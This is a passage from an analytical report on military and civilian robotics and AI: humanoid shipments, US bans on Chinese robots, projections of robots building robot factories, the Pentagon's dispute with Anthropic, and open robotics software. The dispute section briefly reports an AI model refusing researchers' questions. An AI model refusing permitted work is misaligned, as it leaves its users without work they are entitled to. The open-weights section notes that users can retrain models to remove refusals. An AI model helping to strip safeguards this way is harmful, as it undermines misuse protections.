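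The firms that count shipments agree that China leads. Chinese companies made about 90 per cent of the humanoids shipped in 2025 and, by Smart Analytics' count, more than 97 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies from all other countries shipped fewer than 600 in those six months. In 2025 the American companies Tesla, Figure AI and Agility together shipped about 450, according to Rzeczpospolita's *USA boją się chińskich robotów. Zapadła przełomowa decyzja*.

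China also leads in four-legged robots. The Chinese research firm GGII estimated that Unitree alone sold about 23,700 in 2024, nearly 70 per cent of the world total. Unitree began with a Chinese student's project, though American military funding had already done much to show that such machines could work.

Many Chinese humanoid robots cost less than $16,000 to $20,000, while Western ones cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Rzeczpospolita. Chinese makers can buy motors, gears and batteries from nearby suppliers. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, so a university laboratory can buy one out of an ordinary research budget.

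Most humanoids do not yet do what people usually call work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data production, which means recording robots' movements as they perform tasks and using the recordings to train AI. Another 19 per cent greeted or served people, for instance in shops and pharmacies. About 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13 per cent) and warehouses (5 per cent). TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent, but that figure may well include robots rented out to dance at shopping centres.

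### What armies have bought

Armies have bought hardly any humanoids. In the best-documented military trial, Foundation, a San Francisco company with Pentagon contracts, sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in early 2026. Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, citing CNBC, reports that each could lift 20 kilograms but was not waterproof and had limited battery life. Dnevnik.hr's *Ukrajina želi ratne humanoidne robote na prvoj crti bojišta* mentions the front line in its headline but describes a closed demonstration of fetching supplies at an undisclosed place. Foundation's managers said humanoids were not ready for front-line combat.

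The company has said that it wants to build up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027, roughly the number Counterpoint expects all manufacturers to ship in 2026, and lease them for about $100,000 a year each. Its chief executive promises a successor robot with "superhuman abilities", and Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports the company's claim that humanoids could become weapons by 2027.

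Foundation's research contracts are with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*. The Marine Corps also planned to test whether a Phantom could place explosives on doors. The contracts' $24 million, if all received in 2025, would have equalled about 5 per cent of the $440 million that IDC estimates humanoid makers earned worldwide.

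Ukraine began funding its own military humanoids in July 2026 through a Brave1 grant competition. In Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*, the head of Brave1 says the first ones will be simple. By September the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, was aiming for a humanoid to kill a Russian soldier within six months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*. Ukraine's actual orders are for wheeled and tracked robots. In 2025 its forces received about as many of those as there were humanoids shipped worldwide.

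Four-legged robots are closer to military use than humanoid ones. The US Marine Corps has tested some with guns and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's army showed one carrying a rifle during an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. Several armies have modified Unitree's commercial robots, though the company says it did not authorise this. China publishes little about its military purchases, so its army may have more walking robots than is publicly known.

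### The American restrictions

In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or using humanoids linked to China, Russia or Iran. VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng* points out that the clause covers only the armed forces, not civilian sales. Within days, the FCC went much further by adding foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which bans new models of them.

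According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, the definition of these devices covers mobile ground robots that weigh over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with their docking station and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls how they navigate, collect data or take remote commands. It exempts fixed factory arms and medical robots, but not robot vacuum cleaners or lawn mowers.

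Like the drone rule, this one mainly affects China. *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026) reports that the United States was the largest export market for Chinese humanoids in 2025. The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out* cites the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that Unitree's biggest customers are American universities and research institutions. These customers can still buy older models, but not next year's. The rule is meant to protect the American robot industry, but it could cause American robotics research to fall behind.

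By late October the FCC had exempted a few robot makers. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists several makers of warehouse vehicles and other mobile robots, but no large Chinese humanoid maker. On 28 October President Trump ordered trade talks on robots and said he might impose tariffs depending on the result, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

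American factories may eventually fill the gap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path* reports that Hyundai plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, and that Tesla is converting two car production lines in California to make its Optimus humanoid.

The security worry has some basis. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* describes an incident in which someone remotely gained access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes. Officials also fear that a hostile government could take control of robots bought for American homes and warehouses and use them.

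### A workforce as a reserve army

RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) develops this idea into a general argument:

1. A general-purpose robot learns a new job through a software update, so a warehouse robot could become a guard or a supply carrier in an afternoon.
2. A modern economy that relied on robots would need millions or tens of millions of them.
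3. The factories that build robots for work can also build them for war, as car factories built tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.
4. Any country with a large robot workforce therefore has a potential army, whether or not it wanted one.

If this is right, military demand matters less than it seems, because civilian customers would fund the development of robots that armies could use. Governments would also have a reason to restrict civilian robots that no soldier has used.

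Robots might be most useful to an army behind the front, as horses were. In August 1914 the British Army took well over 100,000 horses from farms and businesses in about two weeks. Horses did many kinds of civilian work, and most of those the army took pulled wagons and guns rather than carrying cavalry.

RethinkX concedes that combat would require weapons, tougher machines and secure communications, but these are large exceptions.

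A military robot needs more protection than a warehouse robot because it has to survive mud, rain and shrapnel rather than a dropped box. If it can carry 20 kilograms, as the first Phantom could, 12 kilograms of armour would leave 8 for its load. Its joints also have to be waterproof, which new software cannot achieve.

Many civilian robots depend on wifi, on remote computers or on a person who takes over when the software can't handle a situation. A jammer can cut off all of these. A fibre-optic cable would avoid jamming but could snag when the robot walks around corners, so the robot would have to operate without outside help. Vision of Humanity cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots still fail at nine out of ten tasks, including everyday household ones. An army would also have to write and test combat software before sending it to the robots as an update.

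A humanoid that uses 500 watts and has a 1,000 watt-hour battery would run for two hours. In a factory it can walk to a charger, but near the front someone has to bring fresh batteries or run a generator, which brings back the noise that troubled the Marines.

Dnevnik.hr reports that a typical humanoid may need about 20 motors just to move and stay upright, and that losing one important motor can disable it. As with early computers, the more parts a machine needs, the more often it fails. If each motor lasts 2,000 hours on average, a robot that needs all 20 will run for about 100 hours between failures, while a vehicle that needs four will run for about 500. Shocks and dirt would shorten both times, and few army workshops have spare humanoid joints.

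Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, told CNBC that humanoid robots are well suited to stairwells, ladders and basements. But given the choice, an army would often prefer ten wheeled carriers to one humanoid.

The point about factories is stronger. Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus and Google Cloud employee, thinks military power will depend on combining AI with robots and building them in large numbers, according to Vision of Humanity's summary of his argument. Armed machines use many of the same batteries, sensors and motors as civilian ones, so a country with a large robot industry could start on purpose-built military robots sooner, though this would still take time. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and did not reach very high output there until 1944.

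There are currently too few civilian humanoid robots to serve as a military reserve. About 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, mostly in China. That is the size of a small brigade, and the robots need recharging every few hours.

### Robots that build robot factories

A much larger robot industry could change this quickly. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all human mental work and then direct physical production. Robots could build factories that make more robots, which would build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages.

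| Stage | What happens | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI watches workers through cameras, gives them advice and reorganises whole firms | Physical output rises about tenfold, once |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots replace human physical labour, including in making robots | The number of robots doubles about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on a very small scale build larger structures | Output could double in days or weeks |

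The tenfold rise comes from multiplying three guesses: workers become about twice as productive, firms become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the yearly doubling in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to a little under half the value of its buildings and machines. If it made only more buildings and machines, it could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

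The second method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. New factories take longer to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper labour for making the robots lowers it to about a year.

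Doubling would then speed up, because robots get cheaper as makers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling time is one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots. If this continued, the doubling time would reach zero after six years, which is impossible, so there must be a physical limit. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide to that limit, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

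They call the note rough and say they are not very confident in its methods. For comparison, the last doubling in the number of industrial robots took about six years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure with a better method. He uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it made its own workers. He finds that it would double about every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. He assumes no new inventions beyond AI that can do human work. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double.

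### Rivalry between states

Military rivalry would make the process hard to stop, though it isn't the main incentive, since the profits alone would be enormous. Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete for the military technology that rapid growth would make possible, and think a country with a lead could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A government that held back for safety would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

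Governments might therefore subsidise robot factories long before they had any use for the robots as soldiers. They would also have more reason to withhold the best designs from other countries and, perhaps, from their own citizens.

### Objections to the explosion

Both calculations assume that the hardest problem, getting AI to control a machine as well as a person controls a body, has been solved. The 90 per cent failure rate on everyday tasks suggests that a solution is still some way off. Davidson and Hadshar think AI will automate physical work later than mental work because training data for physical work are scarcer. Robots are now performing tasks to collect data and reduce that shortage.

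Their first method treats all factory output as interchangeable, but a biscuit factory cannot make machine tools. Binder's tables account for this by tracking what each industry buys, but they still describe an economy at normal speed, where an extra transformer or machine tool is available for roughly the usual price. In a rush to build, the slowest supplier would limit the pace. Davidson and Hadshar admit that one slowly improving type of equipment could hold up everything else. The magnets in robot motors, which come mostly from one country, might cause such a delay for a few years.

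The payback calculation uses today's wages. Once there are millions of robots, the work they do will be worth less, and a robot that earns half as much takes twice as long to pay for itself. This matters to investors because it reduces profits, though it has less effect on whether the robots can physically be built.

Towns might also block factories, and governments might tax robots. Binder replies that someone somewhere would allow them and become much richer. He is probably right if building an automated economy is as easy as he thinks, but advanced chip factories are also very profitable, and only a few places have them.

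The estimates may also be too low. Evolution did not select for the fastest way to copy a machine, so machines could copy themselves much faster than fruit flies reproduce.

So far, sales figures provide little evidence about any of this. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, but people built those robots, and fast growth is easy from a base of a few thousand. Smart Analytics expects shipments of 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a doubling about every 16 months even without self-building factories.

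Even if robots start building robots, ordinary people might not be able to use them to build more at home. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a single robot could copy itself, because that would take a whole set of factories, each making parts for machines that make other machines. The owners of a complete set could expand production very quickly, but someone with one robot would still have to buy the next.

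### Answers to the four questions

Military demand brought driverless cars forward, probably by several years, because companies hired people and adopted methods from the DARPA races. It also paid for much of the early American work on legged robots. But Honda had shown a walking humanoid in 1996 without military funding, and the recent boom in humanoids owes much more to civilian AI and Chinese parts. Honda's robot never found a market, so the ability to walk was not enough to make a humanoid sell.

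DARPA did not keep control of what it had paid for. Google, SoftBank and Hyundai owned the most famous walking robots in turn, and Chinese companies then took most of the market. The American government now controls which new foreign models Americans can buy, and the Pentagon decides the exceptions.

Businesses have been able to buy a capable four-legged robot since 2020, and a university or a well-off hobbyist can now buy a small humanoid for the price of a cheap car. More companies make humanoids than make advanced chips. China alone has over 140 humanoid makers, though two of them account for about three-quarters of world shipments. Users can change the software on some models.

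Until July 2026, access to these robots depended on their price and usefulness. The Marines rejected the mule because it did not suit their needs, and civilians bought wheeled robots because they found them useful. The American ban is the first clear case of a government taking access away, and it came before any army had bought humanoids in large numbers. Officials acted partly on what such robots might do in a war, so civilian access can shrink because of expected military value as well as actual military demand.

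## Advanced AI models and the armed forces

A robot that works without an operator needs software to interpret its camera images and plan its movements. Much of this software now starts as a general AI model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, images and video. Engineers then train the model further on recordings of robots at work, as Google did in 2025 when it adapted its Gemini model to control robot arms and humanoids. The companies that build these models sell them mainly to offices, programmers and the public, so the armed forces are only one of their many customers.

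The Pentagon has more influence over these companies than one would expect from its spending. In March 2026 it declared one of them a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use a model for every lawful purpose.

### Who pays for the models

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Most of it was for data centres and the chips inside them.

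Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has estimated that AI makes up about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* puts that budget at about $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, so the AI share would be roughly $10 billion.

| Spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
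| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | Planned by the companies |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | Requested from Congress |
| AI in the defence budget, fiscal 2026 | about $10 billion | Estimated from Scharre's 1 per cent |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and some military AI is probably counted in the budgets for aircraft and missiles. But even if the true military figure were five times as high, the four companies would still spend more than 14 times as much, whereas in 1962 the government bought every American chip.

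Military spending is too small a share of the total to do much to set the pace of general AI. If the Pentagon stopped buying AI now, the next models would probably arrive at about the same time. Military spending matters more in narrow fields where there are few commercial customers, such as software that can recognise a tank under camouflage netting or guide a drone after its radio link has failed.

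### Government-owned data centres

The $46 billion request would let the Pentagon buy much more computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the main project, a $29.5 billion plan to build data centres secure enough for classified work and fill them with AI supercomputers. The Pentagon now pays for scattered clusters of chips and wants to plan its computing centrally. An official said the new centres would also serve the rest of the federal government.

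Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports another $4.2 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning computers the government owns rather than rents from a cloud company. It is unclear how these two sums fit within the $46 billion.

The purchases might raise prices a little for everyone else. If the Pentagon spent all $46 billion in one year on the same things the four companies buy, it would add about 6 per cent to their demand. The price formula used earlier for motors gives a rise of about 8 per cent while supply is slow to respond and less than 2 per cent once it has caught up. The real effect would be smaller, because the four companies are not the only buyers.

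Congress had not granted the money by late November 2026. The whole $46 billion is in the $350 billion reconciliation request, along with the drone money. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of that request into their regular spending bill, but MeriTalk's examples are missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, not AI infrastructure.

As with the drone money, approval looks unlikely. In June, two senior Republican appropriators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that the bill would pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option'*). In mid-November, the party's Senate leader, John Thune, was still unsure the bill had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

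The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticises funding defence through reconciliation. It says that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it, and that a stopgap budget does not extend programmes funded this way. A data centre needs power, staff and new chips every year, so a single payment would be a poor way to fund one.

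Even if Congress paid for everything, the Pentagon would own the computers but still need a company to supply the models that run on them, and that company might set conditions. DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as hurrying to bring commercial models into military work.

### The terms each side wanted

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then sought the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

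Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose targets without human involvement. It also considered mass surveillance of a country's own people incompatible with democracy. A promise to stay within the law would not resolve this objection, because the law may permit surveillance that the company opposes.

The Pentagon feared that a model with built-in limits might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the two incidents behind this fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

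After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He signed the formal determination on 3 March 2026, four days after the announcement, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The designation let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Trump also ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products.

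### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of Title 10, the part of American law that covers the armed forces, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
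| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and a separate order by Hegseth barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (New York Post, 2026).

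The Washington case depended partly on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that, given the rest of the list, "manipulate" must also imply bad intent, which Hegseth had never claimed to find. Two of the three judges disagreed, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson agreed with Anthropic on this point.

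By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm adds that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, and that the government went on using Claude after the designation. The majority considered this continued use limited and was not persuaded by it.

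The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its public views on AI safety, while the majority in Washington found that he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice FASCSA requires but called this a harmless error. The majority cited the urgency of the situation, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

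The Pentagon's case is weakest where it likens an open supplier to a saboteur. A supplier that says openly what its product will not do seems much less dangerous, because the buyer can go elsewhere. But a contractor could build Claude into a larger system, and the soldiers who use it might not know its limits. No company can fully predict when a model will refuse a request, either. The Pentagon therefore had a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of some systems. It is harder to see why the Pentagon needed a power that National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes as traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers.

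On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the petition, saying Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it.

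A think tank aligned with Trump has backed the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, citing the company's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government told the D.C. Circuit that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

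Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

### Control without being the main buyer

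The surviving designation applies to work for the Pentagon and does not stop civilians from using Claude. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that whether the designation covers a contractor's own office work will depend on the case.

Anthropic's military contract was worth $200 million, but the company claimed during its lawsuit that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The claim is plausible because a firm with both military and civilian customers may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon job.

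When Intel turned down the terms of the Pentagon's advanced chip programme in the 1980s, it lost only that business, whereas Anthropic lost other customers as well. Chinese police forces paid for much of the technology in facial recognition, but the Pentagon did not need to do the same with AI models. It had influence because many other companies did not want to lose it as a customer.

The dispute could also change what other AI companies offer. The former officials warn that no company can promise safe products if any limit the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation. A company that reads the ruling this way may leave such limits out of its next contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning could apply to a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. These are still predictions, and a full rehearing could make them irrelevant.

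Neither a win for Anthropic nor a win for the Pentagon would give robot owners more control. If Anthropic wins, the maker of a model can still decide what customers may do with it, and if the Pentagon wins, the state can put more pressure on the maker. Owners would have more control only with a model that they can run on their own machines and change.

### The warning about open research

Most AI research has been unusually open, with scientists publishing their methods and often their code. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned that military demand would end this openness, as governments restricted exports, publications and researchers to protect their lead in experts, data and chip factories. They also expected governments to draw civilian researchers into military work. China had already involved leading universities in weapons programmes through its policy of fusing civilian and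 military research.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that governments are more likely to restrict a discovery, as a precaution, when they don't know how much it matters in war. In two hypothetical scenarios they describe, a university laboratory has to adopt military classification rules, and scientists find their programme absorbed into a defence-funded laboratory. With controls on chips already in place, they expected similar limits on software and algorithms.

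This prediction came true for exports, but only for a few months. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Two months later its AI Action Plan promoted the distribution of open-source models and datasets, the opposite of what the 2024 paper had warned of. The limits on chip exports remained, but they began in 2022, before either paper was published.

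AI research has become more secretive, mainly because companies chose not to publish, and armies had little to do with it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Some government censorship may go unnoticed, since journal readers can't tell when a result has been classified, but there is no sign of anything like the wartime secrecy orders on patents.

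The prediction about recruitment has held up better. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That June, the US Army swore in four people from the technology industry, including executives at Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels. These examples show expertise in the field moving towards military work, after recently moving away from it. However, these people and companies joined willingly, so the examples don't show the undisclosed recruitment that the 2025 paper describes.

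The 2024 paper recommends that governments regulate weapons research and military datasets directly and leave basic research and general-purpose models alone. It also recommends that universities set public limits on how much military work they accept. German universities have argued about such limits for forty years.

### Universities that bind themselves to civilian research

Around 70 German universities have a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986. Most of these universities adopted the clause voluntarily, and the wording is often too general to rule out a particular project.

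Supporters say a clause protects scientists from pressure to pursue defence funding and lets students know what their work will be for. It may also make work with colleagues abroad easier. Opponents say it restricts scientists who want to help defend their country, an argument that became more persuasive after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They also doubt that anyone can separate civilian from military research in a field like robotics, where the same navigation software can guide a tractor or a military supply vehicle.

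Bavaria banned civil clauses in 2024. Its universities must now work with the armed forces if the state ministry decides, at the federal government's request, that national security requires it. Opponents challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025. They argue that academic freedom should allow universities to refuse military work, while supporters argue that it should allow individual scientists to accept it.

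A civil clause affects who pays for research, who sets its goals and whether the results stay open, but it cannot stop an army from reading a published paper. Such clauses may help a little to keep results open, because a laboratory without military contracts has less reason to accept secrecy. The Bavarian law is fairly good evidence for the prediction about recruitment, since a government used legal powers to bring universities closer to the armed forces, though the law does not require universities to keep anything secret.

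### Four months behind

Open-weight models give civilians more control over the software than closed models do. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. Users of a closed model send requests to the company's computers, and the company can change the terms or cut off their access.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. The gap is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's score on an index that combines many tests.

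Four months is very short by the standards of other technologies. But the figure compares only released models, so a company with a stronger unreleased model may be further ahead. The tests mostly involve text, code and mathematics, and a model that scores well on them may still fail at simple physical tasks such as picking up a cup. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubled every four months, open-weight models would always be limited to tasks half as long, and the difference in length would keep growing.

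The index also does not measure whether people can run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, needs 500 gigabytes of memory, while a good laptop has 32. Although anyone can have a copy, most people would have to rent a server from another company or use a smaller, weaker model. A robot that has to work without a network connection is also limited by its onboard memory.

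Openness also depends on companies continuing to release their models' weights. If a company stopped, hobbyists could not easily train a replacement, because training a leading model costs far more than writing flight software for a drone. They could keep using the last version released, as Americans can keep flying their old drones, but it would soon be out of date.

### The public version

Companies chose to restrict some of the most capable models of 2026, mainly to prevent misuse. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon later that month with restricted access. In the 1990s, by contrast, foreign users of web browsers got a version with weaker encryption because of American export rules.

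Epoch's figure does not measure the gap these restrictions create. A member of the public may have a model with a very high score but be unable to use the function that matters most for security work. The armed forces may get better access. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity abilities, even after excluding the company.

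The restrictions may not be effective for long, because once an open-weight model is as good at hacking as the restricted ones, its users can retrain it to remove any refusals. If open-weight models also lag by about four months in hacking, the restrictions would give others only that long to repair weak software. That time may be useful, but having so little of it could also persuade governments to restrict open-weight models. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce against copies already on people's computers, but much easier to enforce against companies that publish new models.

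### Answers to the four questions

Military demand did little to speed the development of today's general AI models. It mattered more at the start, because Pentagon agencies paid for much of the academic AI research of the 1960s and 1970s, when few companies were interested. Commercial spending has since grown so much that the military share is very small by comparison. Even the $46 billion request, if Congress granted it, would mostly buy computers designed for commercial customers.

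A few companies control the leading models through secrecy, the cost of training and their terms of use. Governments influence these companies through rules on chip exports and purchasing, and the American government has tried to use its purchasing rules to decide what limits a company may set on the use of its models. The courts are still deciding how far it can go.

Civilians could use advanced AI models before the armed forces adopted them widely. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, while Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025. Very few organisations can make a leading model, but anyone with enough computing power can modify an open-weight one. Open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones and may not be able to control a robot.

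Public access to advanced AI models has depended mainly on commercial demand and on what companies chose to publish or restrict. So far, the models' military value has affected companies' freedom to set conditions more than the public's freedom to use the models. Public access would be less secure if governments came to see open-weight models as they now see foreign drones, because few companies can afford to train replacements.

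## Open robotics

To control a robot, an open-weight model needs software that connects it to cameras and motors, recordings of robots at work to learn from, and a robot body. Engineers now publish the software, the recordings and plans for the body for free. With about $250 of parts, a hobbyist can build two small robot arms and teach one of them to put a block in a box, but the free releases are not yet enough to make a robot that does the housework.

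### Free software for moving and flying

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a free collection of software that many robotics researchers and companies use. Despite its name, it runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. It splits a robot's work among small programs that exchange messages. One program might send out readings from a laser scanner, a second might turn them into a map, and a third might plan a route. A builder who buys a different scanner only has to replace the first program.

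ROS was developed at Willow Garage, a Californian laboratory that also sold a two-armed robot for $400,000. Few people could afford the robot, and the laboratory closed in 2014. Other people had copies of the software and permission to develop it, so work on it continued, and a non-profit foundation now oversees it. Support for the original version ended in May 2025, and its successor, ROS 2, has a new release every year.

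Small teaching robots that run ROS have cost roughly $600 to $2,000. They can map a room and drive around the furniture. A commercial warehouse vehicle costs far more, but the buyer also gets tested safety equipment, spare parts and technical support. A person who builds a robot with ROS has to test its safety, find parts and fix faults herself.

Open flight software is at least as mature. Betaflight, which Ukrainian drone makers use, mainly helps a person pilot the drone. Two other free programs, ArduPilot and PX4, can fly a planned route without a pilot, and ArduPilot also steers boats and ground vehicles. A home-built drone that can fly a planned route costs a few hundred dollars. It will usually have a worse video link than a DJI drone, and it won't avoid trees unless the builder adds sensors and tunes them. But its owner, unlike a DJI customer, can change any line of the flight code.

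### Teaching an arm by example

Hugging Face is a New York company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In 2024 it started LeRobot, a free library for training robots. When it bought the French robot maker Pollen Robotics in 2025, Hugging Face said robotics should be "open, affordable, and private".

The library supports two desktop arms, the SO-100 and SO-101, whose design files are public and whose plastic parts come from a 3D printer. Sacra's *Hugging Face becomes robotics data hub* puts the cost of an SO-101 at $100 to $130. Training one usually works like this:

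1. The builder makes two arms. She moves the first by hand, and the second copies it.
2. She repeats a task perhaps 50 times while a computer records the camera pictures and the position of each joint.
3. The computer trains a policy, a model that looks at the current picture and joint positions and predicts the next movements.
4. The policy then runs the second arm alone.

Small mistakes can build up, because once the arm drifts into a position that never occurred in the recordings, the next prediction is likely to be worse. One remedy is to predict many movements at a time. If a task takes 500 movements and the policy predicts 50 at once, it makes ten predictions instead of 500, though the arm then reacts more slowly when something moves.

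LeRobot also provides a common format for recordings. *BEAVR* (2025) describes a separate project that uses the same format and controls robots through a virtual-reality headset. The format stores joint positions and commands in ordinary data tables and images in MP4 files, so a laboratory on another continent can train on them the same day.

### Test results

The best results come from narrow tasks. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere built an open system with two arms for about $20,000. They trained a separate policy for each task on ten minutes of demonstrations, and the system could then slot a battery into place or open a small sauce cup 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

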